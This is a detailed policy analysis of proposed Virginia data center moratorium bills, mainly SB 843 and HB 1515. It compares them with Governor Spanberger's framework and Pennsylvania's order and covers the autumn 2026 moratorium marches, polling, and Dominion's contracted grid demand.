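Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had signed an order on data centers a month earlier, on August 18. He called its rules the "strictest guardrails in the nation," according to DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Executive Order establishes state compliance framework for data center development* (2026). Both orders use a threshold of about 25 MW, stop state agencies from signing secrecy agreements, and take data centers out of fast-track permitting.

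Shapiro's order goes further because it puts conditions on permits companies need. Pennsylvania's environmental agency will evaluate an application only if the developer has made a legally binding commitment to the state's standards and has local approval (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Data Center Development*, 2026). The standards require developers to pay all the capital costs of the power plants, transmission lines and local lines needed to serve their data centers. Virginia's SCC has so far ordered up-front payment only for the equipment that connects a data center to the main grid. New applicants for Pennsylvania's sales tax exemption on data center equipment must also meet the standards (Morgan Lewis, *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026).

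The law firm McGuireWoods (2026), which tracks Virginia's data center bills, says the Pennsylvania order imposes no moratorium but may work as one for projects that can't meet its terms. The Virginia order is unlikely to have that effect, because a company that declines to cooperate with Spanberger's framework gives up the state's help with its site but can still apply for an ordinary air permit.

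A similar rule would have a large effect in Virginia, where nearly every data center needs an air permit for its generators. But Spanberger may not be able to impose one by herself. DEQ's review covers emissions, and a developer could argue that the agency has no authority to refuse a permit over electricity costs or a lack of community outreach. The General Assembly could give DEQ that authority, but in 2026 it rejected a bill that would have had the agency enforce site assessments.

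### Why critics still wanted a pause

Several environmental and advocacy groups had demanded a moratorium in the weeks before the announcement, but the plan did not include one. The Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance, a residents' group, welcomed the order but said it would not stop projects already under way, including Google's in Botetourt. The group asked for a special session and a moratorium. On the Democratic blog Blue Virginia, *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"* (lowkell, 2026) called the plan "really excellent overall" but noted that it lacked the pause many people wanted and would depend on how well the state carried it out.

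The critics are right about the delay, because the order can't stop a county from approving a data center and Spanberger's proposals to the legislature would ordinarily take effect no earlier than July 2027. Developers had more than nine months' notice that by-right approval might end for large projects, which gave them a reason to file site plans quickly. A pause would create the same incentive unless it took effect immediately or covered applications that localities had already received.

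Spanberger chose to let approvals continue while the state tightened the rules. The order calls data centers an important part of Virginia's current and future economy and says their growth must be "balanced and sustainable." Her office chose to wait for the regular session in January rather than call the special session that the alliance and the senators had requested. Fishwick said whether new laws apply to projects already under way will depend on how lawmakers write them.

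## The moratorium bills filed in October 2026

Senator Perry released SB 843 on October 13, less than a month after Governor Spanberger announced her framework. Perry filed the bill with Senator Danica Roem of Prince William County, also a Democrat. It would stop approvals of new data centers statewide for three years, which the governor's order did not do.

Other lawmakers also proposed moratoriums. Virginia Mercury's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026) linked the bills to a feeling that the governor's plan doesn't go far enough, and Williamsburg Yorktown Daily described "a slate of bills" for January. SB 843 has had most of the news coverage. More bills may follow, since Delegate Shin introduced HB 1515, the moratorium bill that died in November, more than a week into the 2026 session.

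### What SB 843 would stop

The bill would bar localities from approving a rezoning, special use permit, site plan or plan of development for a data center between July 1, 2027, and July 1, 2030, according to Scott. Potomac Local News also lists special exceptions among the barred approvals. HB 1515 covered the same approvals, so both bills would stop by-right projects that still need a site plan.

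The larger change is at the state level. Potomac Local News reports that the state could not issue any permit, certificate, registration, license or other approval for a data center's development, siting, electric distribution service, interconnection, on-site generation or related services. Scott reports that this ban would apply to the SCC, DEQ and every other state agency.

For most projects, the main state approval is DEQ's air permit for backup generators, and lacking one could hold up a project that has every local approval. DEQ also handles permits for stormwater runoff from construction sites. The state owns most county roads in Virginia, so a campus will often need the transportation department's permission for its entrance. If the bill does cover every agency, a developer would need all local and state approvals before July 2027 to be sure of building.

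In the months before the pause, this would favor by-right projects, on which residents have the least say. A company that won a rezoning in June 2027 would still need a site plan and would probably not get one in time. A company whose land already allows data centers by right could go straight to the site plan.

Accounts of the bill differ on building permits, which a local building official issues after checking the construction drawings against the state building code. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reports that localities, DEQ and the SCC could not approve "any data center building permits." The other accounts don't list them. The phrase is probably shorthand for approvals in general, because neither DEQ nor the SCC issues building permits. If the bill does cover building permits, a company with an approved site plan could not start the next building on its campus during the pause. Otherwise,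 it could keep building.

The ban on state permits could also keep old diesel generators in use, which supporters would not want. An operator that replaces them with cleaner ones may need a new air permit. If the ban applies to permits for existing data centers, the operator would have to keep the old generators until 2030. *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (Krishnan, 2026) describes the bill as blocking permits for new data centers, which suggests that Perry did not intend it to cover existing ones. A committee could settle the question by exempting equipment that lowers a site's emissions.

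### Power lines and on-site power

Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reports that SB 843 would also stop distribution lines, on-site power and related projects that "solely serve data centers." How many projects this would stop depends on how "solely" is interpreted and on who has to approve a line.

Distribution lines carry power at lower voltages over the last stretch to a customer. Utilities usually build them without a separate SCC case, and Dominion does not need the state's permission each time it signs a contract with a data center. If the bill only forbids state approvals, it would not stop any line or connection that doesn't need one. To stop those, it would have to forbid the utility from building the line or starting the service.

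High-voltage transmission lines need the SCC's approval. The bill's ban on approvals for interconnection would probably cover a line from the main grid to a single campus, because that line serves nobody else. Dominion may need a regional line mainly because of data centers, but the line would also carry power to houses, shops and hospitals. Because such lines would not solely serve data centers, the SCC could presumably keep approving them during the pause.

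That leaves out much of what residents object to. Perry complains of "massive transmission lines" that threaten homes, schools, churches and farms, but the largest lines are the most likely to also serve other customers. A stricter bill could cover any line that the utility would not need without data centers. Spanberger's administration proposed this "but for" test to the SCC for dividing costs, and it would probably lead to long arguments over the purpose of each line.

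Developers and utilities could also use the word "solely" to get around the ban. A new substation that serves both a data center and a housing development might be exempt, even if the data center takes nearly all the power. Utilities often have sound engineering reasons to share equipment, so the SCC could find it hard to tell an ordinary design from an attempt to evade the ban.

SB 843's provision on on-site power would keep companies from avoiding the halt on lines by generating their own electricity. A company that faces a wait of several years for the grid can install gas turbines or fuel cells on its own land and start without the utility. HB 1515 would have let a project with local approval do this. Under SB 843, DEQ could not issue the air permit for the turbines.

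### Definitions, expansions and pending applications

HB 1515 used the state tax code's definition of a data center, a facility whose main services are storing, managing and processing digital data. SB 94, Roem's 2026 bill to keep data centers on industrial land, used it too, so it would be a natural choice for SB 843. The definition applies regardless of whether a facility runs AI or how close it is to homes. A moratorium based on it would probably cover the undersea-cable data centers that Virginia Beach wants to keep, as well as hyperscale campuses. Spanberger's proposals start at 25 MW, so they would not affect smaller sites.

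Whether the bills cover expansions matters more. HB 1515 did not specify whether another building on an operating campus counted as a new data center, and accounts of SB 843 suggest different answers. Krishnan refers to new data centers, while Potomac Local News refers to data center applications and "development," which would more naturally include a new building on an existing campus.

An exemption for expansions could cover a large amount of new power demand. Cleanview expects QTS's campus in Henrico County to add another 1,133 MW, more than most entire campuses use. If expansions are exempt, QTS could keep adding buildings while a competitor with an empty site next door waited until 2030. If they are not, any building on the campus that still lacked a site plan would also have to wait. An exemption would also favor the regions that already have the most data centers, since localities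 without a campus have nothing to expand.

Both bills would apply to pending applications because they go by the date of approval. A developer who applied in 2026 would still be subject to the moratorium if the board had not voted by the end of June 2027. As introduced, Roem's SB 94 went by the submission date instead, and would have applied only to applications submitted on or after July 1, 2026. Lawmakers often add such a clause to protect people who have already spent money on an application.

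A clause like that would badly weaken SB 843. Developers would have until the end of June 2027 to file applications, more than eight months after Perry made the bill public, and localities could approve those applications during the moratorium. An earlier cutoff, such as the day Perry released the bill, would protect developers who could not have known about it without giving others a reason to rush.

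### How SB 843 differs from HB 1515

The table compares only these two bills. HB 1515 can no longer pass, but it is the obvious starting point for anyone who wants a shorter or narrower pause.

| | HB 1515 | SB 843 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrons | Delegate Irene Shin of Fairfax County, a Democrat | Senators Russet Perry of Loudoun County and Danica Roem of Prince William County, both Democrats |
| Status in December 2026 | Dead | Filed for the 2027 session |
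| Length | Two years if passed in 2026, one if passed in 2027 | Three years |
| End | July 1, 2028, or sooner if utilities had met all pending data center requests for distribution service | July 1, 2030 |
| Local approvals | Rezonings, special exceptions, special use permits, site plans and plans of development | The same |
| State approvals | Continue | Stop at the SCC, DEQ and other agencies |
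| Power lines and on-site power | Continue | Stop if they serve only data centers |

Supporters of HB 1515 wanted utilities to clear the backlog of projects waiting for power, but SB 843 would block some of those connections. The SCC might no longer be allowed to approve a line for a project that had already waited four years. The queue might then be as long in 2030 as in 2027, unless developers withdrew. SB 843 makes more sense as a way to stop the system from growing while the state decides what it wants than as a way to clear the backlog.

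SB 843 has a single end date that doesn't depend on the queue of pending requests, so it avoids HB 1515's circular end condition. Even supporters misread that condition. Piedmont Environmental Council's *A Renewed Call to Pass Data Center Reform Legislation* told members that HB 1515's pause would last until projects with all their local approvals had connected to the grid, or until 2028, but the bill's text counted every pending request.

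The longer pause would also give lawmakers more time to write permanent rules, because the regular sessions of 2028, 2029 and 2030 would all take place before SB 843 expired. If lawmakers instead passed HB 1515's text in 2027, only the 2028 session would fall within the pause. The 2030 session would open in the month that Spanberger leaves office, so her successor would probably decide on any bill from that session to extend or replace SB 843's pause.

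Potomac Local News reports that SB 843 is meant to give Virginia time to plan for the effects on the grid, transmission and customers' bills. But the provisions it lists only stop approvals, and do not assign the plan to an agency or set a deadline for it. If the bill has no such requirement, the state could reach July 2030 with the same rules and three years of delayed applications. An amendment could require the SCC and DEQ to report to lawmakers before the 2029 session, which would leave two sessions to act on the findings.

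### What would happen to a 300 MW project

If a company were planning a 300 MW data center in Dominion's territory, the effect of a moratorium would depend on how far along the project was by July 1, 2027. The table compares the effect if SB 843 passed with the terms reported in October with the effect if lawmakers instead passed HB 1515 in 2027 with its original text.

| Stage on July 1, 2027 | SB 843 | HB 1515 |
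|---|---|---|
| Seeking a rezoning | No approval until July 2030 | No approval until July 2028 |
| On by-right land, without an approved site plan | No approval until July 2030 | No approval until July 2028 |
| All local approvals and an air permit, but no power line | Stopped if the line serves only data centers and needs state approval | Not stopped |
| Under construction | Can continue with the approvals it has, but may not get new ones | Can continue |

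The company seeking a rezoning would lose the most time. Under either bill, the county could probably keep reviewing the application and could still reject it. But rezoning decisions are due within 12 months, so the deadline for an application filed in January 2027 would fall in January 2028, two and a half years before SB 843's pause ended. Unless the bill suspended that deadline, the board would have to reject the project or get the company's consent to a delay. Most companies would presumably consent, since they would otherwise have to start again in 2030.

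A pause could delay a data center's opening by less than the length of the pause, because large projects already wait years for power. Under HB 1515, Dominion could have planned the power line and the SCC could have approved it while the rezoning waited, so a one-year pause might not have delayed the opening at all. SB 843 would hold up the line as well as the rezoning. Dominion's engineers might still do the studies, but the SCC could not approve the line before July 2030, and construction would come after that.

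Both bills would also stop the company on by-right land. A state law would add most to localities' own powers here, because the Horne ruling went against Fairfax County's halt on site plans. The company would have a weak claim to an exception. Virginia law protects a landowner's "vested" right to a project against later zoning changes only if the owner has a significant government approval for that project and has spent substantial money relying on it. Zoning that allows data centers is not usually enough.

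If the company's site plan were approved in June 2027 instead, it would remain valid until at least June 2032, because approved site plans in Virginia last at least five years. The company could wait out the whole pause without applying again, which is another reason to expect a rush.

The two bills differ most in their effect on a company that has every approval except the one for its power line. HB 1515 would not have restricted the company, and might have helped it by keeping competitors out of the queue. Under SB 843, the company must wait if the line serves only its campus and needs the SCC's approval. The work can go on if the line also serves other customers, or if the SCC approved it before July 2027. The company's vested right to use its land for a data center would probably not help, because that right does not oblige the state to approve a power line.

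The wait could be expensive, because a company that signed an electric service agreement with Dominion after January 1, 2027, would come under the GS-5 rate class and have to post between $135 million and $450 million in collateral for 300 MW. If a state law blocked the line, the contract would determine whether Dominion had to release the collateral, and the parties might well end up in court.

Construction that has already begun would mostly continue, since neither bill cancels an approval. But a company may build a 300 MW project as several buildings, one after another. If its site plan and air permit cover only the first two, SB 843 would stop the third. HB 1515 might have stopped it too, depending on whether a third building counts as a new data center. The worst outcome under SB 843 would be a finished building that could not operate because its dedicated line still needed the SCC's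 approval and the company had no permit for gas turbines. An exception for projects under construction would prevent this, and supporters of a pause would lose little by accepting it.

Both bills mainly target planned data centers across the state, although some of these already have site plans and others would never have been built anyway. Data centers would keep opening for several years after a moratorium began.

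### Why a senator from Loudoun wants a halt

Perry might seem an unlikely sponsor of a moratorium because her county has more data centers than any other in Virginia and depends on them for much of its revenue. *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers* (Thompson, 2026) describes her as representing the state's "data center alley."

Her stated reasons are electric bills, transmission lines and a lack of control. In a statement released with the bill, she said the industry had "grown unchecked and without guardrails for years" while families' bills rose. She said Virginia could not "keep rubber-stamping new data centers" when it can't manage the ones it has.

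Perry's proposed remedy has changed more than her description of the problem. At the January 2025 news conference where she introduced that year's package of bills, she also said the industry had largely grown unchecked. She said there were "no laws to reform" and offered "a framework for responsible growth," according to *Bipartisan legislators look to wrangle Virginia's data center growth*, an article on Democratic delegate Rip Sullivan's website. That framework would have let data centers keep coming under new rules, while SB 843 would stop them first.

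Neither of Perry's own bills on grid costs, SB 960 and SB 339, became law in the intervening 21 months, and Virginia Conservation Network lists SB 339's House companion, HB 658, as defeated. Bills for SCC review of large projects failed in both years. Given that record, a lawmaker could reasonably conclude that the legislature will not write strong rules while approvals continue, and that a halt would pressure the industry to accept them. Perry does not give this reason in her statement; it is an inference from the record.

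The claim that the industry has no guardrails is weaker than it was in 2025 because of the new laws on site assessments and generators and the SCC's rulings on grid costs. But none of these measures limits how many data centers a locality can approve or how close they can be to homes, so Perry's complaint about rubber-stamping still has some merit, especially for by-right projects.

Her point about existing data centers is a reason for better enforcement as much as for a pause. SB 843 would not make an operating data center quieter or move a transmission line. It could keep the problem from growing while the state worked on it, but only if the state did that work. SB 843 also would not lower electric bills soon, because Dominion already has final service agreements with data centers for more than twice the power the whole industry used in 2024, and many of those projects could go ahead under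 the bill.

Loudoun has practical reasons for its position. A pause would slow the growth of its data center tax revenue, but the county would still collect taxes on existing buildings and computers. It also has to accommodate the substations and power lines that come with half of the state's industry. Its supervisors had already asked their staff to study a local pause, but that probably could not cover by-right applications. Only the General Assembly clearly has the power to impose the full halt that the board was considering.

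A statewide pause would also protect Loudoun from some of the disadvantages of acting alone. If only Loudoun stopped approvals, developers could go to neighboring counties, which would collect the new tax revenue. Loudoun residents might still get new transmission lines to serve those projects, and would help pay the higher grid costs. SB 843 would prevent developers from moving projects to other Virginia counties, but they could still go to Maryland or Pennsylvania, which belong to the same power market.

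Roem's path to the bill was similar to Perry's. Her 2026 bill would have allowed a data center on any suitable industrial site, with no limit on the total, but lawmakers turned it into the much weaker site assessment law. SB 843 would stop approvals even on industrial land, where her earlier bill would have sent data centers.

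## The marches for a moratorium, October and November 2026

The March for a Moratorium began in Alexandria on October 10, 2026, three days before Senator Perry released SB 843. The CCAN Action Fund hosted the two-week series with partner groups that varied by stop. The Virginia chapter of the Sierra Club, a national environmental group, took part in Alexandria and co-sponsored the marches in Virginia Beach, Roanoke and Richmond. According to Appalachian Voices, the series continued in Winchester on October 15, Leesburg on October 17, Culpeper on October 18, Danville on October 19, Virginia Beach on October 20, Roanoke on October 21 and Richmond on October 24.

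These places have had very different experiences of the data center industry. Leesburg is the seat of Loudoun County, the center of the industry, and Culpeper County is in a building boom. In Virginia Beach and Roanoke, where the industry is still small, people marched partly over costs that come from data centers elsewhere.

On its page for the series, the CCAN Action Fund asked people to sign up for the nearest march, listen to local speakers, meet their neighbors and call on state leaders to support a moratorium. The organizers wanted the state to establish safeguards before approving any more data centers. Their invitations did not specify the safeguards or the length of a pause, and they went out before SB 843 was public. People who wanted a one-year pause and people who hoped for a permanent ban could both take part, so attendance is weak evidence of which bill the marchers would prefer.

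### Virginia Beach

The Virginia Beach march took place on the afternoon of Tuesday, October 20, at Town Center, the city's main business district. Residents from across Hampton Roads called for a statewide pause until the state has examined how data centers affect the environment, infrastructure and communities. The Virginia League of Conservation Voters, which lobbies on environmental bills, sponsored the march with the CCAN Action Fund and the Sierra Club chapter. The sponsors announced beforehand that elected officials would join residents and community groups in asking the state to "slow down" and work out protections first. Local news outlets do not appear to have reported how many people came, who spoke or whether any official replied, so the march is weak evidence of how much the region supports a state pause.

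Better evidence of local opinion comes from earlier in the year. Residents packed Virginia Beach council meetings for months before the council agreed in June to turn data centers away, WTKR reports, and one of them thanked the council "for choosing humanity over data centers." In July, people in Chesapeake joined a national day of protest. According to another WTKR report, one participant expected the city to get a data center eventually and did not oppose them in general, but wanted them where they wouldn't harm residents. The same report includes a warning to politicians before the November elections: "data centers don't vote. People do." Cox and Doucette also found residents and officials in Hampton Roads who hoped land-use rules could manage the projects. People with these views might support a pause while the state writes rules, but many might also be satisfied with strict zoning alone.

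In August, Virginia Beach had stopped considering permits for new data centers for up to 12 months, so the marchers already had most of what they were asking the state for. SB 843's pause would last longer, until 2030, and would clearly cover by-right projects, which the city's pause may not. It would also apply in Newport News and other nearby cities, where Virginia Beach's council has no authority.

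Electric bills are another reason to march in Virginia Beach, which has few data centers. Households there buy their electricity from Dominion, so they help pay for power plants and lines that serve data centers in other regions, whatever their own city council decides.

### Alexandria, Roanoke and Richmond

Organizers planned the first march from a brewery in Alexandria's West End to Plaza 500, a commercial center just over the line in Fairfax County, according to *March starting in Alexandria to rally for Virginia data center moratorium* (Leayman, 2026). Developers plan data centers at Plaza 500, and Dominion has proposed a substation there. The marchers were to call for a statewide moratorium and ask the Fairfax County Planning Commission to reject the substation. The organizers' partners included the Save Bren Mar coalition, La ColectiVA, Mothers Out Front and Third Act Virginia, a group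 for older activists.

Alexandria is an independent city, so its residents do not elect the Fairfax County supervisors who appoint that commission. Residents of the city of Roanoke likewise have no vote in Botetourt County. But both cities elect members of the General Assembly, which could stop projects in either county.

More than 200 people gathered in Roanoke's Grandin Village neighborhood on October 21, according to WFIR's *Hundreds rally in Grandin Village demanding statewide data center moratorium* (2026). They marched along Grandin Road, held a community forum and watched a documentary, *Vs. Goliath*, at the local theater. By then, Google was grading land for its Botetourt campus and considering a second site in Roanoke County. The sponsors included the Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance, which had asked for a moratorium in September, and Protect Our Water Heritage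 Rights, a coalition known for fighting a gas pipeline in the region.

The Roanoke marchers complained about water and electric bills, as people did elsewhere, but secrecy seems to have bothered them just as much. Andrea Midkiff, a Roanoke County resident, objected to agreements "signed behind our backs, behind closed doors" and to the influence of a small group of people who each hold positions on several economic development bodies and local boards. A moratorium alone would not fix this, because officials could keep negotiating with companies in private during the pause and announce the deals when it ended. Governor Spanberger's proposed ban on local nondisclosure agreements addresses the complaint more directly, although Midkiff doubted that the governor would act and had more hope in the General Assembly. Delegate Sam Rasoul, a Democrat who represents Roanoke, supports a pause until environmental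 and utility safeguards become law.

The last march was at the Bell Tower in Richmond's Capitol Square on Saturday, October 24. Hundreds of people came, citing rising energy costs and environmental concerns, Nwoko reports. The crowd was probably larger than the one at the "Enough Is Enough" rally, which a coalition of environmental, consumer and justice groups held at the same spot on July 11. WTVR (2026) reported dozens of people at the July rally, and the station reported hundreds in October. Such counts are rough, however, as Henrico Citizen's *Henricoans among nearly 200 at Capitol Bell Tower rally* (2026) gives a higher figure for July than WTVR's "dozens" suggests.

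### From new rules to a pause

Several groups behind the marches had not always wanted a moratorium. In 2024, the coalition seeking changes to the industry asked for more careful and open planning, especially about power use, but said it was not calling for a moratorium in Northern Virginia, according to Sierra Club's *Here's What Happens When Big Data Takes Over a Small Town*. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council was among those who explained that position.

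The Charlottesville station WVAX reported from a day of lobbying in Richmond that by February 2026 the council and its partners had made a pause their main goal. They wanted one because demand from proposed data centers had led to proposals for gas plants and transmission lines. Albemarle County, around Charlottesville, had no large data center proposals but still faced the lines and a second gas plant nearby. Local zoning can do little about this because the decision that causes it is made in another county.

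Other groups joined during the budget negotiations in June. On June 17, Virginia LCV (2026) called for a pause after the House dropped its environmental conditions for data centers and the Senate proposed a tax on data centers' polluting generators. The group called the Senate plan a "pay-to-pollute model." In CCAN Action Fund's *Too Fast and Furious*, environmental groups also rejected a House proposal, backed by Spanberger, for a commission to study the industry further. They wanted an immediate halt to approvals, permits and grid connections until strong protections were in place.

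This history suggests that many of the organizers see a pause as a way to get rules that the legislature has repeatedly declined to pass. If lawmakers passed strong enough rules in 2027, some of these groups might accept them without a pause, but residents fighting a particular project would probably still want one.

### The event beside the Hanover data center

On November 11, representatives of more than a dozen environmental groups gathered outside the Hanover Humane Society, a few hundred feet from the hyperscale data center that the county had allowed by right. Blair St. Leger Olson of Virginia LCV said that in the area, Big Tech "breaks ground before we're able to fight back."

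The site illustrated that complaint well. Hanover residents had already organized against several other data center proposals, and at the July rally in Richmond one of their leaders, Jennifer Corpus, called the county proof that "people can be stronger than corporate money." But residents can defeat a project that way only if officials have to vote on it, and the one beside the humane society didn't require a vote.

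Heckt reports that the groups wanted a statewide pause on new permits and grid connections until the state adopts stricter rules on water use, energy infrastructure and siting. They also asked for:

- more openness about how companies build and run data centers
- stronger protection for people who live nearby
- an end to other customers paying for energy infrastructure built for data centers
- clean energy for the facilities
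- protection for drinking water sources and private land

These demands are more specific than those in the march invitations but come from the same concerns. Appalachian Voices had named water supplies, air quality, electric bills and the risk of more fossil fuel use. The Hanover groups added siting, which matters most to people who live next to a proposed building. They also wanted to stop grid connections, as the CCAN Action Fund had in June, while the march invitations covered only approvals and new development.

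Stopping connections would have a much larger effect than stopping approvals. The building behind the speakers was already under construction, so a pause on approvals would probably not stop it, but a ban on new connections could keep it from opening. The same is true of many projects that have every local approval and are waiting for Dominion to connect them. SB 843 would stop some of those connections, but probably not the ones that need no state approval.

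Timing is a bigger difference. Elena Schlossberg of the Coalition to Protect Prince William County said, "The pause needs to happen now," and that the groups could not wait six months or a year. Even if lawmakers passed SB 843 early in the session, it would not take effect until July 2027, almost eight months after the event.

Some of the groups had stood beside Spanberger when she presented her framework in September. Like her, they want to ban nondisclosure agreements and strengthen protections for air and water, but they objected to letting approvals continue while lawmakers consider her package. Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center acknowledged that the SCC was changing who pays for the grid, but called its work "slow" and "incomplete."

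The Chesapeake Bay Foundation's presence may be the most significant change. Jay Ford, its Virginia policy manager, said the foundation had not supported a moratorium in the last legislative session. It works on the health of the bay and the rivers that feed it, and had been warning about water supply during a year of severe drought. An established group's change of position within a year is better evidence that support for a pause has grown, at least among environmental organizations, than another appearance by the Sierra Club and Schlossberg's group, which have fought the industry for years.

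### What would have to happen before approvals resumed

The Pause to Protect Virginia campaign has published a more detailed list of conditions on the same subjects as the Hanover demands. The table compares some of its main conditions with state policy in early December 2026.

| Subject | What the campaign wants first | State policy so far |
|---|---|---|
| Siting | Public hearings for larger projects; no data centers close to schools, playgrounds or daycare; no harm to farmland, wetlands, forests or historic places | Governor's proposal to end by-right approval above 25 MW needs a vote |
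| Secrecy | No nondisclosure agreements, and full disclosure of expected effects | Ban covers new agreements by state agencies, not localities |
| Electric bills | No increase for other customers because of data centers, including from market prices | New large customers must cover direct connections; most shared costs stay in the common pool |
| Air | Clean backup power, continuous emissions monitoring, no on-site fossil fuel plants | Stricter standard for new diesel generators |
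| Water | Public needs come first, and data centers replenish what they use | Limits on cooling for new data centers in part of eastern Virginia |
| Noise and light | Faster work on a noise rule, and a new rule on light pollution | DEQ is developing noise rules |

The state has started on several of these. Heckt reports that DEQ is studying where water is scarce enough east of Interstate 95 to justify limits on evaporative cooling, which can use hundreds of millions of gallons a year, and that its report was due in November. The agency is also studying how quietly data centers can run and aims to make that level the standard for all of them. Such a standard could address the constant hum that most local limits allow.

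But the state's measures are mostly narrower than the campaign's conditions. The new generator law, for example, still allows diesel, while the campaign wants backup power that does not pollute the air nearby. Some conditions would also affect existing data centers. One would bring their on-site power plants under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a program in which several states make power plants pay for their carbon emissions. Lawmakers could adopt that rule without a moratorium.

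It would be hard to say when the state had met all the conditions. Lawmakers could end by-right approval with a single law, which would be easy to verify, but there is no similar test for whether data centers are "good neighbors." Virginia may not be able to meet the condition on electric bills on its own, because it includes market prices that the state doesn't control. The pause might never end if approvals could not resume until every condition was met.

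Under SB 843, the pause would last until July 1, 2030, even if lawmakers adopted every rule in 2028, and it would end then even if the state had done none of this. A bill could instead list a few specific laws and regulations, end the pause when they took effect, and set a final date in case they never did. HB 1515 had a similar structure, but its condition was the queue for power, which lawmakers don't control. New rules would be a more workable condition because the legislature and state agencies can write them.

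### What Virginians told pollsters

Turnout at the marches can't show what most of the state's more than 8 million people think. People who go to a march usually care more about an issue than those who stay home, and many heard about the march from a group they already belonged to. The same few organizations sponsored several of the stops, so the eight events were not independent signs of opposition. The Sierra Club chapter's petition for a pause, *Enough is Enough*, had 905 signatures by late August, short of its goal of 2,500.

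The Christopher Newport University poll released in early February 2026 is a better guide to general opinion. Large majorities supported noise studies and keeping data centers away from parks and historic sites. Cardinal News reports that 63 percent of Virginians also favored site assessments that consider water, the electric grid, carbon emissions and farming, and that the same share wanted laws requiring new data centers to get their energy from renewable or nuclear sources. The poll's margin of error was 4.4 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain even the 63 percent majorities.

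| Proposed law | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise studies for data centers near homes or schools | 81% |
| No data centers within a mile of a national park, state park or historic site | 69% |
| Site assessments covering water, the grid, carbon emissions and farming | 63% |
| Renewable or nuclear energy for new data centers | 63% |

The results show broad support for state rules but don't establish support for a moratorium, which the published questions did not cover. The poll can't distinguish people who favor all four laws because they want data centers to keep coming on better terms, which is close to Spanberger's position, from people who would prefer a complete halt and favor the laws as the strongest measures on offer.

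The poll's questions, as Cardinal News summarizes them, also don't mention what the rules might cost. Support for a moratorium could be quite different if a pollster reminded people of lost construction jobs and local tax revenue, or of higher electric bills if building continues. The poll came before the electricity tax, the SCC's July order and the marches. A useful survey for the 2027 session would ask separately about a pause of a stated length and about rules without a pause.

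Legislators can learn things from a march that they can't learn from a poll. A person who tells a pollster that noise studies are a good idea may never think about data centers again, while someone who spends a Saturday at the Capitol is more likely to call a delegate's office or vote on the issue. A few hundred determined people can matter a lot in a local race, even if they are a small share of the state. But four years of marches would not make them a majority, and a governor, who runs statewide, has more reason to watch the polls.

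### Support across party lines

Organizers often describe opposition to data centers as nonpartisan. Midkiff said in Roanoke that it was one of the few things in recent years that had "united us." Schlossberg told Fortune (2025) that the fight had "never been red versus blue" but was between people who wanted to industrialize places and the residents who live there. The magazine reported that voters were already asking Virginia candidates at libraries, farmers' markets and high school football games about a temporary moratorium. Neuman (2026), in *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics*, describes a similar national split that doesn't follow party lines.

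Activists have an interest in saying this, so politicians' positions are stronger evidence. WFIR reports that both major-party candidates in 2026 for the congressional district that includes Roanoke, Republican incumbent Ben Cline and Democrat Beth Macy, supported pausing new approvals until safeguards were in place. Candidates who disagree on most things would be unlikely to take the same side if either thought it would lose them votes. But the position committed them to fairly little, because members of Congress don't vote on Virginia's moratorium bills.

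State politicians are divided within each party. Among Republicans, Senator Sturtevant called for a moratorium in August, while Youngkin vetoed even site assessments. Both patrons of SB 843 are Democrats, but so is the governor who rejected bans. The House voted 90 to 7 for site assessments in 2026, which shows wide agreement on mild rules, but there is no comparable recorded vote on a pause.

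## The dispute as the January session approaches

As of December 2026, Virginia's legislators had not held a recorded vote on a moratorium. They could hold the first in the session that opens on January 13. The industry firmly opposes a pause. Heckt quotes Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, who said "a top-down, statewide moratorium is the wrong approach" and that many local governments, economic developers, business leaders and labor unions agree. She warned that states signaling they are "closed for business" risk losing investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue to "neighboring areas or other states."

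The Piedmont Environmental Council has based its case for a pause mainly on the electric grid. Its *Two Bills with potential to pause data center approvals* supported HB 1515 as "a critically needed pause to let the infrastructure catch up." The council's president, Christopher Miller, blames Dominion for what he calls a "crisis by contract." In the council's *We need a Plan for the Future*, he says the utility privately agreed to supply "power far beyond what is available" and now uses those agreements to press the state for new plants and lines.

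### Would a pause relieve the grid?

Dominion had contracts with data centers for 54,900 MW at the end of October. The data centers it serves used only about 4,000 MW at the 2025 system peak, according to a letter to PJM from Blackwell (2026), who directs the utility's data center business. Blackwell also explains what a developer commits to at each stage of contracting.

| Contract | What it commits the developer to | Capacity in July 2025 |
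|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter | A $250,000 deposit for a study of 9 to 12 months, with no duty to go on | 30,100 MW |
| Construction letter | Repaying Dominion's spending if the project is canceled, and signing a service agreement before power is turned on | 7,100 MW |
| Electric service agreement | Collateral and the rates for its customer class | 9,800 MW |

Almost two-thirds of the total was for studies. Dominion doesn't count that capacity as firm, so Miller's description of the contracts as promises of power is too broad. The description fits the construction letters better, because Dominion reserves capacity for a project once the developer signs a letter.

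The service agreements are mostly with data centers that are already connected, which can use much more power than they do now. At the 2025 peak, they drew about 41 percent of their contracted capacity. Companies fill buildings with computers gradually and often contract for more power than they end up using. DiGangi reports that the agreements covered more than 12,000 MW by October 2026, or three times the 2025 peak. Neither moratorium bill would stop a company from installing more servers in a building that already has power.

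Contracted capacity, including the construction letters, was 16,900 MW in July 2025. Demand would be about 6,900 MW if data centers kept using 41 percent of their capacity, and more than four times the 2025 peak if they used all of it. Dominion forecasts 16,600 MW by 2046 and told PJM that its service agreements and construction letters support the forecast through 2045. That is true only if customers eventually use nearly all their contracted capacity, and so far they have used far less. Even so, demand is likely to rise substantially without any new approvals.

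Demand was already set to rise faster in 2026, before any pause could begin. Dominion Energy's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025) attributes the faster growth to new transmission lines that would end a shortage of grid capacity in Loudoun County.

The growth would also continue for years. Dominion typically turns on the power about three years after it orders the equipment with the longest delivery times. If it ordered a data center's equipment at the end of 2026, the data center would open around the end of 2029. Under the GS-5 rate class, the data center could then take up to four years to reach full demand, so its electricity use might still be rising in late 2033, more than three years after SB 843's pause ended.

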